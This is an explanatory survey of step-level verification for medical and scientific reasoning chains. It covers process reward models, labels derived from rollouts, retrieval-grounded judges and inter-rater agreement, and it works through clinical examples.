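# Step-level verification of scientific and clinical reasoning chains

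## Reasoning steps and the models that check them

Step-level verification means checking each step of a language model's written reasoning instead of judging only the final answer. Developers now routinely have models write out their reasoning before answering hard questions, and researchers are trying to check that reasoning in medicine, chemistry, biology and physics. Most of their methods came from mathematics, where a wrong step is fairly easy to recognise. A step in a diagnosis or a synthesis plan usually has no proof behind it, so anyone checking it must first decide what would make it right.

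### Chains and steps

A reasoning chain, or trace, is the sequence of steps a model writes between a question and its answer. A step is a part of the chain small enough to get its own label or score.

Take an invented case. A 19-year-old woman has a fever, a sore throat, pus on her tonsils and a positive rapid test for group A streptococcus. Her record notes anaphylaxis after penicillin in childhood. An exam question asks which later complication antibiotics help to prevent, and a model writes:

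1. The fever, the tonsils and the positive test point to streptococcal pharyngitis.
2. First-line treatment for streptococcal pharyngitis is amoxicillin, so she should start amoxicillin.
3. Antibiotic treatment of this infection lowers the risk of acute rheumatic fever.
4. The answer is acute rheumatic fever.

The answer is right. Step 2 would put the patient in danger, because amoxicillin is a penicillin.

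The boundaries between the numbered steps depend on how the chain is divided. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) list the usual ways to do this: at sentence ends, at blank lines, by grammatical analysis of who does what to whom, or by asking another language model. Simple rules depend on how the model formats its text, so one model's step may contain three claims and another's only one. Step 2 above contains two, a general fact and an instruction for this patient, and a finer division would separate a good step from a bad one. Recent models add a complication because their chains contain hesitation and backtracking. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that most existing metrics still give a low score to a wrong step that the model later takes back, although the model has repaired the chain as a whole.

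### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

A verifier is any model or program that judges a chain or its steps. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a trained verifier that gives one score to the whole chain. Its training data are sampled chains, each labeled 1 if the final answer matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't, so nobody has to read the steps. A process reward model (PRM) gives every step a score between 0 and 1. To train a PRM, people or software must supply step labels, which mark individual steps as "correct" or "incorrect". Most of the expense and debate in this field concern where those labels come from.

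*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes the ORM and the PRM as functions. The ORM takes a question q and a full response x and returns a probability, ORM(q, x), that the final answer is correct. The PRM takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns a probability for that next step, PRM([q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁], xₜ). In the throat case, the PRM therefore scores step 2 given the patient's record and step 1.

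Early work on both kinds of verifier used mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first broad comparison, on grade-school word problems, and found that process and outcome supervision gave similar rates of wrong final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on competition problems, using about 800,000 human step labels, and found that the process reward model (PRM) clearly outperformed the outcome reward model (ORM).

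Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, carried the design over to medical questions, and their version shows the mechanics well. They start from an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters and place a marker at the end of every step. At each marker the model assigns a raw number to two possible next symbols, "+" for correct and "-" for incorrect. If those numbers are a and b, the step's score is r = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which always falls between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

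L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of step i (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), rᵢ is its score, and the sum runs over all steps. Only the first term applies to a correct step and only the second to an incorrect one, so a step's loss is small when its score is near its label. The ORM's loss has the same form, with a single label and a single score.

Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of the throat case 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.97, and the labels are correct, incorrect, correct and correct. Using natural logarithms, the steps contribute 0.05, 0.51, 0.11 and 0.03 to the loss, for a total of 0.70. If the PRM had scored the incorrect amoxicillin step 0.90 instead of 0.40, that step would have contributed 2.30 and the total would have been 2.49. Such confident mistakes account for most of the training loss.

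To compare whole chains one needs a single number per chain. Yun and colleagues take the lowest step score, so that a chain scores as its weakest step:

score of chain = min(0.95, 0.40, 0.90, 0.97) = 0.40

An outcome reward model (ORM) trained only on final answers could reasonably give the same chain a score close to 1. A chain's single score matters most in best-of-N, which samples N chains and keeps the answer from the one the verifier scores highest.

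Yun and colleagues credit the minimum rule to Lightman and colleagues, whose default was instead the product of the step scores, read as the probability that every step is correct. For the throat case the product is 0.33. Lightman and colleagues also tried the minimum, with almost the same result (77.6% of test problems solved, against 78.2% with the product). They note that the product puts long chains at a slight disadvantage. Nine steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.63, while three steps at 0.90 each multiply to 0.73, so the product ranks the shorter chain higher and the minimum ranks the longer one higher. The minimum has some appeal for clinical use, since one dangerous step should be enough to reject a plan, however many harmless steps surround it. But one good step that happens to score low is also enough to reject the chain.

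The meaning of a step score also depends on how annotators labelled the steps. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", a step that states something incorrect or that one would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before it counted as correct and every step from it onward as incorrect, so their PRM estimates whether the chain is sound *so far*. Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first mistake but left later steps unlabelled. They allowed a third label, neutral, for steps that are ambiguous, or sound without making progress. Yun and colleagues label each step separately. In the throat case, the true statement about rheumatic fever in step 3 would be incorrect under the first scheme, unlabelled under the second and correct under the third.

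### Why mathematics was the easy case

The word problems that Uesato and colleagues used all have whole-number answers, so a program can check an answer by comparing two numbers. The steps are nearly as easy to check, because two careful people will usually agree on whether an algebraic rearrangement follows from the line above.

Mathematics also has the less obvious advantage that a wrong step tends to spoil the answer, so labels on answers carry a good deal of information about steps. Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM only on final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own answer-based labels only 77% of the time. It had apparently learned to recognise sound steps because that was easier than computing the answer. They warn against expecting the same result in other fields, since it may depend on how rarely bad reasoning in mathematics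 produces the right answer.

A model sometimes reaches the correct answer through invalid steps. One model solved a problem about face masks by writing that there are "2 days in a day" and still arrived at the correct 12. On harder problems, a correct answer is much weaker evidence that the steps are valid. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the ProcessBench benchmark, where invalid chains with correct answers reach 51.8% on a set of Olympiad-level questions.

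The same literature offers a little early evidence about science. Lightman and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained PRM on recent Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of secondary school. With 100 sampled chains per question, the PRM chose the right answer for 80.0% of the chemistry questions and 86.7% of the physics questions, compared with 71.7% and 82.2% for self-consistency, which takes the most frequent final answer. But there were only 60 chemistry questions and 45 physics questions, so the PRM's lead was five questions in chemistry and two in physics. The exam problems also have definite answers and are much closer to school mathematics than to planning a synthesis.

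The throat case shows problems that don't arise in checking algebra. The exam key can be used to check the last line but not step 2. Judging step 2 requires knowing the first-line treatment, which can't be worked out by logic alone, and reading the patient's record, where a single line reverses the advice. Even step 1 is only probable, because some people carry the bacterium while a virus causes their sore throat, so "point to" is accurate and "prove" would be too strong.

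Yun and colleagues also note that the verifier's parameters may not contain the medical knowledge needed to judge a step, and that the verifier cannot learn the reasons behind labels from the labels alone. They therefore give the PRM relevant documents along with the chain.

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that recent gains in machine reasoning have come largely from mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. For tasks with several acceptable outcomes, developers rely on learned scores and on language models acting as judges, but these scores are only proxies for what people want. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to use mechanical checks wherever they exist, such as verifying arithmetic or replaying the calls a model made to outside tools. Where none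 exists, researchers can use a judge with a written rubric but should treat its verdicts as weaker evidence. Some scientific steps, such as unit conversions and dose calculations, can be checked mechanically, but many clinical steps cannot.

### What "correct" can mean

People may mean at least six different things when they call a reasoning step correct. The amoxicillin step is correct in only some of these senses.

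| Sense of "correct" | What one checks | Step 2 of the throat case |
|---|---|---|
| It leads to the right answer | Whether chains that continue from this step reach the known answer | Passes: this chain ends correctly |
| It is true | Whether its factual claims hold | The general claim passes |
| A source supports it | Whether a guideline, a paper or the case record backs it | Passes on the general recommendation, fails on the patient's record |
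| It follows from earlier steps | Whether the steps before it justify it | Passes: step 1 gives the diagnosis |
| Experts accept it | Whether qualified people would endorse it | Fails |
| It is safe for this patient | Whether acting on it could cause harm | Fails |

A verifier built on any of the first four senses could approve this step. The source test is the most delicate because its verdict depends on which passage the judge reads. A sentence naming amoxicillin as first-line treatment supports the step, but an exception for allergic patients one paragraph later contradicts it.

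Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in published work under four headings that overlap with this list. *Groundedness* means agreement with the question and any documents supplied with it. *Validity* means freedom from error in the inference itself. *Utility* means contribution to the right final answer. *Coherence* means that the chain has already introduced everything a step relies on, though they concede that people disagree about how much a writer may leave out. Expert acceptance and patient safety, which arguably matter most in medicine, have no heading of their own. This is reasonable for a survey that relies heavily on mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

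The survey gathers some evidence that the senses of "incorrect" differ often enough for the choice among them to matter. On REVEAL, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, verifiers' skill at judging groundedness correlated only weakly with their skill at judging validity. One model did well at matching steps to evidence but fell more than 10 percentage points behind its rivals at judging logic. Similarly, PRMs trained on rollout labels, which record whether continuations sampled from a step reach the known answer, did markedly worse at finding invalid steps than PRMs trained on direct judgements of validity, even with the same underlying model. Validity and coherence were much more closely related. A verifier's good record in one sense is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another, and anyone claiming that a verifier "detects incorrect steps" should specify which sense they mean.

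Rubrics can sharpen or blur the distinctions. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has a judge rate chains from 1 to 5 separately for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. That is better than a single grade, but the factuality scale takes off points for both errors of fact and "unsupported assumptions", so a true statement with nothing behind it can lose marks just as a false one does. The two faults need different treatment. A step is *supported* if the case facts, the earlier steps or a cited source give adequate grounds for it. If the model had announced a streptococcal infection from the sore throat alone, before anyone ran the test, the statement would have been true but unsupported.

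One more property often gets mixed up with correctness. A chain is *faithful*, in the sense that Nwadike and colleagues use, when it reflects the information the model really relied on to produce its answer. They suggest a simple test: change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. Replace amoxicillin with a suitable non-penicillin antibiotic in step 2, and the answer to the exam question should stay the same, which suggests that the step did little work. A chain can be faithful and wrong, or sound and unfaithful. Step-level verifiers score the text on the page, and a high score is no evidence about the computation behind it. (Other authors use "faithful" for plain consistency with the question and the earlier steps, so the word needs care.)

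### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Once "correct" means "experts accept it", the experts' agreement with one another becomes part of the measurement. The obvious figure, the percentage of steps on which two raters give the same verdict, flatters everyone when most steps are fine. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

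Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave as many "wrong" marks as they actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two physicians each read the same 100 steps and mark 10 as wrong, but they both mark only 3 of the same steps. Each marks 7 steps that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 83. They agree on 3 + 83 = 86 steps, or 86%. By chance they would both say "wrong" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of steps and both say "correct" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, for a total of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. A verifier is meant to find errors, and despite their 86% agreement, the physicians disagree on 14 of the 17 steps that at least one of them marked as wrong.

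By the same arithmetic, a verifier that approves every step would agree with either physician 90% of the time but have a kappa of exactly 0.

Kappa depends on how common errors are. If each physician had marked 50 of the 100 steps as wrong and they had still agreed on 86, kappa would be 0.72. If kappa is low on a set with few errors and high on a set with many, the difference may therefore reflect the sets more than the raters. Kappa also doesn't show whether the raters are right, since two raters who share a mistaken belief can agree perfectly.

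Human raters disagree about whether reasoning steps are correct even in grade-school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues had two people check chains that had reached the right answer. For one of their best systems, an average of 3.5% of these chains contained a wrong step. The figure falls to 0.5% if both raters must object and rises to 6.5% if one objection is enough. They had already dropped about a fifth of the training labels because the annotators agreed too little with their colleagues or the problems were ambiguous.

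## Labelling steps by whether they lead to the right exam answer

Medical exams have answer keys, so the easiest way to label a reasoning step is to check whether it leads to the correct answer. Most of this work uses two collections of multiple-choice questions. MedQA contains questions from professional licensing exams, including the US exam, in versions with four and five options. MedMCQA contains more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Neither includes labels for reasoning steps, but researchers can produce these labels from the answer key by sampling.

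### From an answer key to step labels

A program cuts a chain off after step i and has a language model write N continuations from there, each ending in an answer. It then counts the continuations that reach the keyed option. Yun and colleagues give the two usual ways of turning the count into a rollout label, both of which come from work on mathematics:

hard label: yᵢ = 1 if at least one of the N continuations reaches the keyed answer, otherwise 0

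soft label: yᵢ = (continuations that reach the keyed answer) / N

If two of eight continuations succeed, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.25. Nobody has to read the step.

The argument for treating these numbers as labels of correctness has three premises:

1. A sound step raises the chance of a right answer, and an unsound step lowers it.
2. Sampled continuations measure that chance.
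3. The option letter records whether the answer is right.

All three are shakier in medicine than in school arithmetic, and the option letter is the easiest place to see why.

### Lucky letters

Suppose a step is worthless and each of its eight continuations picks one of four options at random. Each continuation misses the keyed option with probability 0.75, so all eight miss it with probability 0.75⁸, or about 0.10. The worthless step therefore gets a positive hard label about 90% of the time. With five options, the figure is about 83%.

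Real models don't guess uniformly, so these figures are illustrations. The true rate will be higher on questions a model can already answer, because the model can ignore the worthless step and work from the question alone. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model used in much of this research, gets about 61% of five-option MedQA questions right unaided.

Soft labels reduce the problem but don't remove it. The worthless step now averages 0.25, though with eight continuations it still scores 0.5 or more about 11% of the time. A developer could also require more successes, such as five out of eight, before calling a step correct. Only 3% of worthless steps would then pass, but on a hard question where the model succeeds 40% of the time after a sound step, only 17% of sound steps would pass.

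In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. Results got worse as the threshold rose, so they advise counting a step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. This is sensible when the answer is a number that a model would rarely hit by luck, but much less safe when the model can guess from four options.

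One remedy is to remove the answer options. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) did this in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, arguing that options let a model guess without proper reasoning. They started with 192,000 questions from MedQA and MedMCQA and dropped those that were short, that three small models all answered correctly, that asked for the incorrect option, or that had several correct answers. They then had GPT-4o, a commercial model, remove questions with ambiguous answers and rewrite the rest without options. About 40,000 questions remained.

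Without option letters, a program can't check answers by simple comparison, because many diseases have several names. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the key. The check therefore depends on a language model's judgement, which the exam key was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Sound steps that end badly

Sampled continuations measure the chance that a *particular model* will reach the answer. Yun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty this creates with a MedQA question about a patient with suspected Graves' ophthalmopathy, an eye disease linked to an autoimmune disorder of the thyroid. Steps 1 and 2 of the model's chain interpret the symptoms well and give thyroid disease as the likely cause of the bulging eyes. Step 5 wrongly attributes the eye symptoms to an overactive sympathetic nervous system instead of autoimmune disease in the eye socket, and the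 chain ends on option E, while the answer key gives C.

Experts accepted steps 1 and 2 and rejected steps 5 and 6. Rollout labelling, however, gave steps 1 and 2 low scores because the answers that followed from them were wrong.

A model that reasons from the sympathetic theory may reach the wrong answer from almost any step, even a sound one. Suppose it reaches option C from step 2 only 10% of the time. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.9⁸, so the sound step gets a hard label of 0 in 43% of cases, compared with 10% for the worthless step with random continuations. A tempting wrong option can therefore make a sound step more likely to be labelled 0 than a worthless one.

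Sampling more continuations would make the estimate steadier, but it would converge to 0.10 because the model is weak, not because the step is flawed. This problem should be worst on hard questions, and Yun and colleagues found that rollout labels match expert labels much less closely on those questions.

### Unsound steps that end well

The amoxicillin step in the throat case has the opposite problem. The exam question doesn't depend on the choice of antibiotic, so nearly every continuation still reaches the keyed answer, and the dangerous step gets a label at or near 1 under either formula. The method assumes that an unsound step lowers the chance of a right answer, and that assumption fails here even though the sampling works perfectly and the option letter is right.

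Zhang and colleagues describe this as confusing a value model, which estimates the chance of eventual success from the current position, with a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct. Training a PRM on rollout labels amounts to training a value model.

They compared three sources of labels by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They labelled the same 860,000 chains separately with rollouts and with a language-model judge, and took the human labels from the dataset of Lightman and colleagues. In ProcessBench, a verifier must find the first wrong step or confirm that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its success rates on flawed and flawless chains. The last column gives the accuracy when the PRM chooses the best of eight chains.

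| Source of step labels | Training chains | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the label sources in opposite orders. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a PRM loses nothing by giving a high score to a chain that gets there through a bad step. (None of the three beat a simple majority vote among the eight chains, which scored 66.2%.)

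Rollout labels look worse on a narrower test. Zhang and colleagues selected the ProcessBench chains that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. A PRM trained on a public set of rollout labels located the error in 3.8% of these chains, averaged over four problem sets, while a PRM trained from the same starting model on human labels located it in 38.2%. One of the four sets has only seven such chains, but the gap is also wide on the larger sets.

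Yun and colleagues found a related weakness in medicine. The PRMs they trained on hard or soft rollout labels did worse than self-consistency when used to pick the single best chain, and helped only modestly when combined with voting.

### MedS3: penalising steps that lose ground

In *MedS3*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues try to fix the label itself. They start with about 8,000 questions from 16 public datasets, which cover exam knowledge, biomedical research, long clinical texts, diagnosis and statement matching. Every question has a fixed answer that a program can check. Llama 3.1 8B writes the chains, and trained versions of it later serve as the answering model and the PRM. Before the search, the team drops questions that the model always gets right and limits those it never gets right to a third of the set.

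The chains come from Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial chains in repeated rounds:

1. The program walks down the tree and at each fork takes the step with the highest v + 2√(ln n_parent / n), where v is the step's current value, n the number of visits to it and n_parent the number of visits to the step before it. The second term steers the search towards neglected branches.
2. The model writes several alternative next steps. If the current value is already 0.9 or more, the model goes straight on to an answer, and after a wrong step it may write one reflection.
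3. The model answers the question several times from the new position. The share of right answers becomes the step's value.
4. The program updates every earlier step on the path, setting its value halfway between the old value and the average of its children, weighted by visits.

In one example, the question has five options and the correct answer is C. The model answers C, D, E, C and E. Two of the five answers are correct, so the step gets a value of 0.4. If the previous step had a value of 0.2 and no other visited child, its value would rise to 0.3.

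In the third stage, unlike in ordinary rollouts, the model answers without writing further steps. A step at depth k gets 15/k attempts, with a minimum of three. By the earlier calculation for random guessing, a worthless first step on a five-option question would lead to at least one correct answer 96% of the time, and a worthless fifth step 49% of the time.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained the PRM directly on these values. They conceded there that rollout value is not the best measure of an intermediate step. The later version replaces it with what they call a soft dual-sided label, which also looks back at the step before:

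yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ − max(0, vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁)⌉ if vᵢ < vᵢ₋₁

yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ⌉ otherwise

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose three successive steps have values of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The value drops at the middle step and doesn't recover at the next, so a penalty of 0.6 is subtracted, giving 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, which rounds up to 0. An ordinary hard label would have been 1. If the third value were 0.9, there would be no penalty and the middle step would get a 1. Jiang and colleagues want this exception so that the PRM doesn't penalize useful reflection, though it also covers a plain mistake that the next step happens to correct.

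Rounding makes the "soft" label binary, so each step is marked either correct or incorrect. A step that leaves the value unchanged gets a 1 if that value is above zero, although Jiang and colleagues also describe the label as assessing whether a step is necessary. The amoxicillin step also gets a 1, because it doesn't make the keyed answer any less likely. The new label can catch an error that lowers the model's chance of success, even in a chain that ends correctly, but not an error unrelated to the question.

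On 11 medical benchmarks, the untrained Llama model averages 59.0% accuracy. Training it on the chains from the search raises this to 68.4%, and using the PRM to choose among 32 chains raises it to 73.1%. Two thirds of the improvement comes from training the answering model and one third from the PRM. A PRM trained on ordinary hard labels reaches only 70.0%, so the backward-looking term seems to help. The PRM adds almost six points on MedQA, but on MedXpertQA, a much harder expert-level exam, it raises accuracy only from 16.2% to 16.4%.

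All of these figures concern final answers. To assess the reasoning, Jiang and colleagues relied on GPT-4o, which rated MedS3's output above that of three rival models. The earlier version also reports that the PRM made no errors on ten of the 11 benchmarks, but it defines an error as a wrong answer outscoring a right one. This result is little evidence of whether the PRM can recognise a bad step.

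The earlier version chose answers by a rule called Vote-Sum. The PRM scores each chain, a program adds up the scores of chains with the same answer, and the answer with the largest total wins. In a MedQA question about a woman's nails, eight of 16 chains answer A, with scores from 0.47 to 0.95, and five answer C, with scores from 0.64 to 0.98. Vote-Sum picks A, as would a plain majority vote, whereas Best-of-N would pick C because the highest-scoring chain gives that answer.

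Vote-Sum averaged 68.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for majority voting and 58.8% for best-of-N with the minimum rule. Nearly all of its lead over voting came from tasks such as diagnosis and fact-checking. It was ahead by only about one point on MedQA and MedMCQA.

In the later version, best-of-N beats Vote-Sum. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the new PRM gives low scores to chains that reach the right answer through faulty steps, which lowers that answer's total. This would be encouraging for step verification, but they don't check this explanation against human step labels.

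### C-MIG: scoring a step by the answer's likelihood

Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *C-MIG*, train a model that diagnoses patients by searching a medical library, summarising what it finds and repeating this up to three times. They score a step by how much it raises the probability that a second, *frozen* model assigns to the correct diagnosis, so they don't need continuations. Training never changes the frozen model, so the same text always gets the same score.

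If the diagnosis consists of L tokens (words or parts of words) a₁ to a_L, and I is the text that the frozen model has read, then

S(I) = (1/L) Σ log p(aₗ | I, a₁ … aₗ₋₁)

gain = S(text with the new material) − S(text without it)

Suppose S is −3.0 with the case description alone and −2.0 with the summary added. The gain of 1.0 means that each token of the diagnosis becomes about 2.7 times as likely on average. Because the score is continuous, a summary about allergic sinusitis can receive some credit when the correct answer is allergic rhinitis, whereas exact matching would give it none.

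Miao and colleagues reward a summary if its gain is at least the median of the positive gains in the same training batch. They reward a later search round only if its gain is larger than the previous round's. They add these rewards to the one for a correct diagnosis and apply the total equally to the whole chain, so a poor summary in an otherwise good chain still receives the same reward as the other steps.

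This avoids crediting steps for a lucky guess at the answer letter, and it doesn't require a model to finish the chain correctly. In the Graves' case, the sound early steps could earn credit even though step 5 is wrong, provided the frozen model connects them with the keyed answer.

C-MIG's gains are uneven. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averages 27.1 on four diagnostic benchmarks, compared with 24.1 for IGPO, an earlier method in which the model under training scores its own steps. The scores combine exact matches with closeness in a standard classification of diseases. Most of the difference comes from the benchmark that matches the training data. On MedQA, rewritten without answer options, C-MIG scores lower than IGPO (15.7 compared with 17.8).

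The choice of frozen model made very little difference. A general 3-billion-parameter scorer led to an average of 24.7, and a specialist medical model ten times its size led to 25.2. Miao and colleagues conclude that the scorer needs no medical expertise. Another explanation is that any text containing the name of a disease makes that name more likely, whether or not it gives a reason, so a summary that only stated the right diagnosis would probably score well. The team acknowledges that a frozen scorer can pass on its own clinical blind spots, and no clinicians assessed the reasoning.

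### Asking a judge for a second opinion

Zhang and colleagues checked the rollout labels against those of a 72-billion-parameter language model, which read each chain as a judge. They discarded every chain where the two labels disagreed about the location of the error, and kept about 40% of the 860,000 chains. A PRM trained on the remaining chains found errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

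They then filtered a larger set and trained their final 7-billion-parameter PRM on it. This PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge itself. The PRM began as a specialised mathematics model, so filtering alone can't explain its higher score, but the result suggests that two flawed sources of labels can produce a verifier better than either.

Zhang and colleagues saw little difference between hard and soft labels before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. They attributed this to soft labels marking many correct steps as partly wrong. In medicine, soft labels did better in the earlier MedS3 experiments, averaging 68.1% against 64.8% for hard labels. Jiang and colleagues had done no filtering, for reasons of privacy and fairness. Guessing may also have affected the results, since a step gets the same hard label whether one lucky attempt in eight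 reaches the right answer or all eight do, but neither team tested this.

It is unclear how well the filter would work on clinical questions. In the Graves' case, a knowledgeable judge would put the first error at step 5, but step 1 already scored low in the rollouts, so the filter would discard the chain. That removes a bad label, but also the kind of hard question a medical verifier most needs to learn from. A judge that relied on the sympathetic theory would be worse, because it would not mark step 5 as an error.

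## Checking steps against retrieved guidelines and literature

Many steps in a medical reasoning chain rest on facts published in guidelines, textbooks or review articles. A judge that reads the right passage can check such a step directly, regardless of the chain's final answer. A retrieval-grounded label is a step label from a judge that reads documents retrieved for the case.

### Supported, contradicted or nothing found

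Comparing a step with the fetched documents can have three outcomes:

| Outcome | What the documents contain | Example from the throat case |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Adequate grounds for accepting the step, given the case facts | Step 3, with a guideline passage on preventing rheumatic fever |
| Contradicted | Adequate grounds for rejecting the step | Step 2, with a passage that rules out amoxicillin after penicillin anaphylaxis |
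| Nothing found | Neither | Step 3, with passages only about tonsil surgery |

Search results are hardest to interpret when the search finds nothing about a step. The step may be false, nobody may have written about it, or the search may have missed a relevant passage. A judge that can only label steps correct or incorrect must still choose one.

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a clinical verifier that scores a proposal 1 for PASS, 0.5 for FLAG and 0 for REJECT. Its sources include clinical literature, drug labels, sepsis guidelines and criteria for choosing scans, but according to the paper they don't cover every specialty. The score had zero weight in the reward in the reported clinical training run, so it's not possible to tell from that run whether including a FLAG verdict helps training.

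### How Med-PRM makes its labels

Yun and colleagues use only two labels in Med-PRM. They produce them as follows:

1. A language model writes 16 chains for each training question. A program drops chains with fewer than three steps or more than nine, and limits the number of chains with correct answers.
2. A search program takes the question plus one correct chain as its query. It fetches 100 documents from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, a rare-disease corpus and StatPearls, a library of clinical review articles.
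3. A second model re-ranks the 400 documents and keeps the best 32. The program adds these to the input in order until they fill 3,072 tokens.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model from Google, reads the documents, the question, the correct answer and the chain, and marks each step 0 or 1.
5. The PRM trains on these labels. Its input includes the documents but not the correct answer.

The training questions are the 10,178 in MedQA's training set and 500 from each of three other collections. The labelling cost about $20 in fees for the commercial model.

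Although the paper's title calls the rewards "guideline-verified", Yun and colleagues don't report the size of each collection or how many of the documents that reached the judge were guidelines. Another medical corpus, built for a model that searches while it reasons (*Med-R3*; Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), has about 1.09 million documents. Guidelines account for 10,000 of them, which is less than 1% of the documents and about 0.4% of the text. Med-PRM's search takes 100 documents from each collection, which makes guidelines more likely to be retrieved, but the re-ranking can still remove most of them.

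The token budget is also tight, at roughly 2,000 words. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) notes that some guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, run to over a hundred pages. The judge therefore reads excerpts, which can easily leave out an exception for certain patients.

### A judge that can see the answer

Under the labelling prompt, the judge should give 0 to a step that lacks logical coherence or has no basis in medical evidence, and 1 otherwise. If the judge follows this instruction literally, a step that the evidence contradicts gets the same label as a step for which no evidence was found. The prompt also requires a 0 whenever the explanation doesn't match the correct answer, and it introduces the chains as "wrong solutions".

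The labels therefore depend on the outcome, though less crudely than rollout labels do, because the judge can still accept sound early steps in a chain that reaches a wrong answer. In the Graves' case, the judge's labels matched the experts' labels. One of the documents stated that double vision and inflamed conjunctiva occur only in true orbitopathy, the autoimmune eye disease. But the judge had also been told that the chain's answer was wrong, so we can't tell from this case how much the document contributed.

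The chain in the throat case ends correctly, so the answer would not help the judge. The judge would have to notice the allergy in the question and connect it with the drug.

At test time, the PRM has to work without the answer. The search changes too. Nobody knows which chain is right, so the program builds its query from a randomly chosen one. A single chain from the Llama model answers about 69% of four-option MedQA questions correctly, so nearly a third of the queries on that exam would come from chains that reach a wrong answer. Those queries may retrieve documents about the wrong disease.

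### What the documents add

A test question about polyhydramnios, an excess of amniotic fluid around a fetus, provides the clearest example of a useful document. Steps 1 to 4 of the chain interpret the findings well. Step 5 states that posterior urethral valves, folds of tissue that block the flow of urine from the bladder, can cause the condition, and step 6 gives the corresponding wrong answer.

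According to one of the retrieved texts, these valves obstruct the outflow of urine and so lead to *oligo*hydramnios (too little fluid). Med-PRM gave high scores up to step 4 and much lower ones from step 5 onward. A PRM trained on rollout labels, without access to documents, gave steps 5 and 6 relatively high scores.

This is better evidence than the Graves' case because the PRM didn't have access to the answer. It is also an easy case for retrieval because the false claim is general and a source states the opposite almost word for word. Yun and colleagues don't report how Med-PRM would have scored the same chain without that text.

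They addressed the question on average with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. They trained a version of Med-PRM on labels from a judge that read no documents. When used to choose among up to 64 chains, this version outperformed PRMs trained on rollout labels, and the full version did better still. Much of the benefit over rollouts therefore requires only a language model that judges the steps directly, not retrieval.

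The ablation measures the accuracy of the chosen answers, so it gives little evidence about whether individual labels improved. The full version also adds documents to both the labelling judge's input and the PRM's, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The most informative missing test would give the judge the documents but hide the answer.

### Med-TIV: searching while judging

Med-PRM searches once, before anyone has examined the chain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Qwen team, argue in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* that a verifier should be able to search again as doubts arise. Their verifier, Med-TIV, works in a loop:

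1. It writes an analysis of the chain.
2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query, and a program returns the three closest matches from about 24 million snippets of PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks.
3. It continues the analysis with the new text, and either searches again or gives a verdict: 1 if the chain is free of errors, 0 if it contains at least one.

Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely by rewarding it. For each chain, the verifier makes several attempts at a verdict. An attempt earns

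reward = (1 if the verdict matches the chain's label, otherwise 0) × (format score)

and training strengthens or weakens it according to

advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts on that chain

If six of eight well-formatted attempts give the right verdict, the average is 0.75, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the program replaces that chain with another. Each of the two training rounds uses 20,000 chains, half of them labeled correct.

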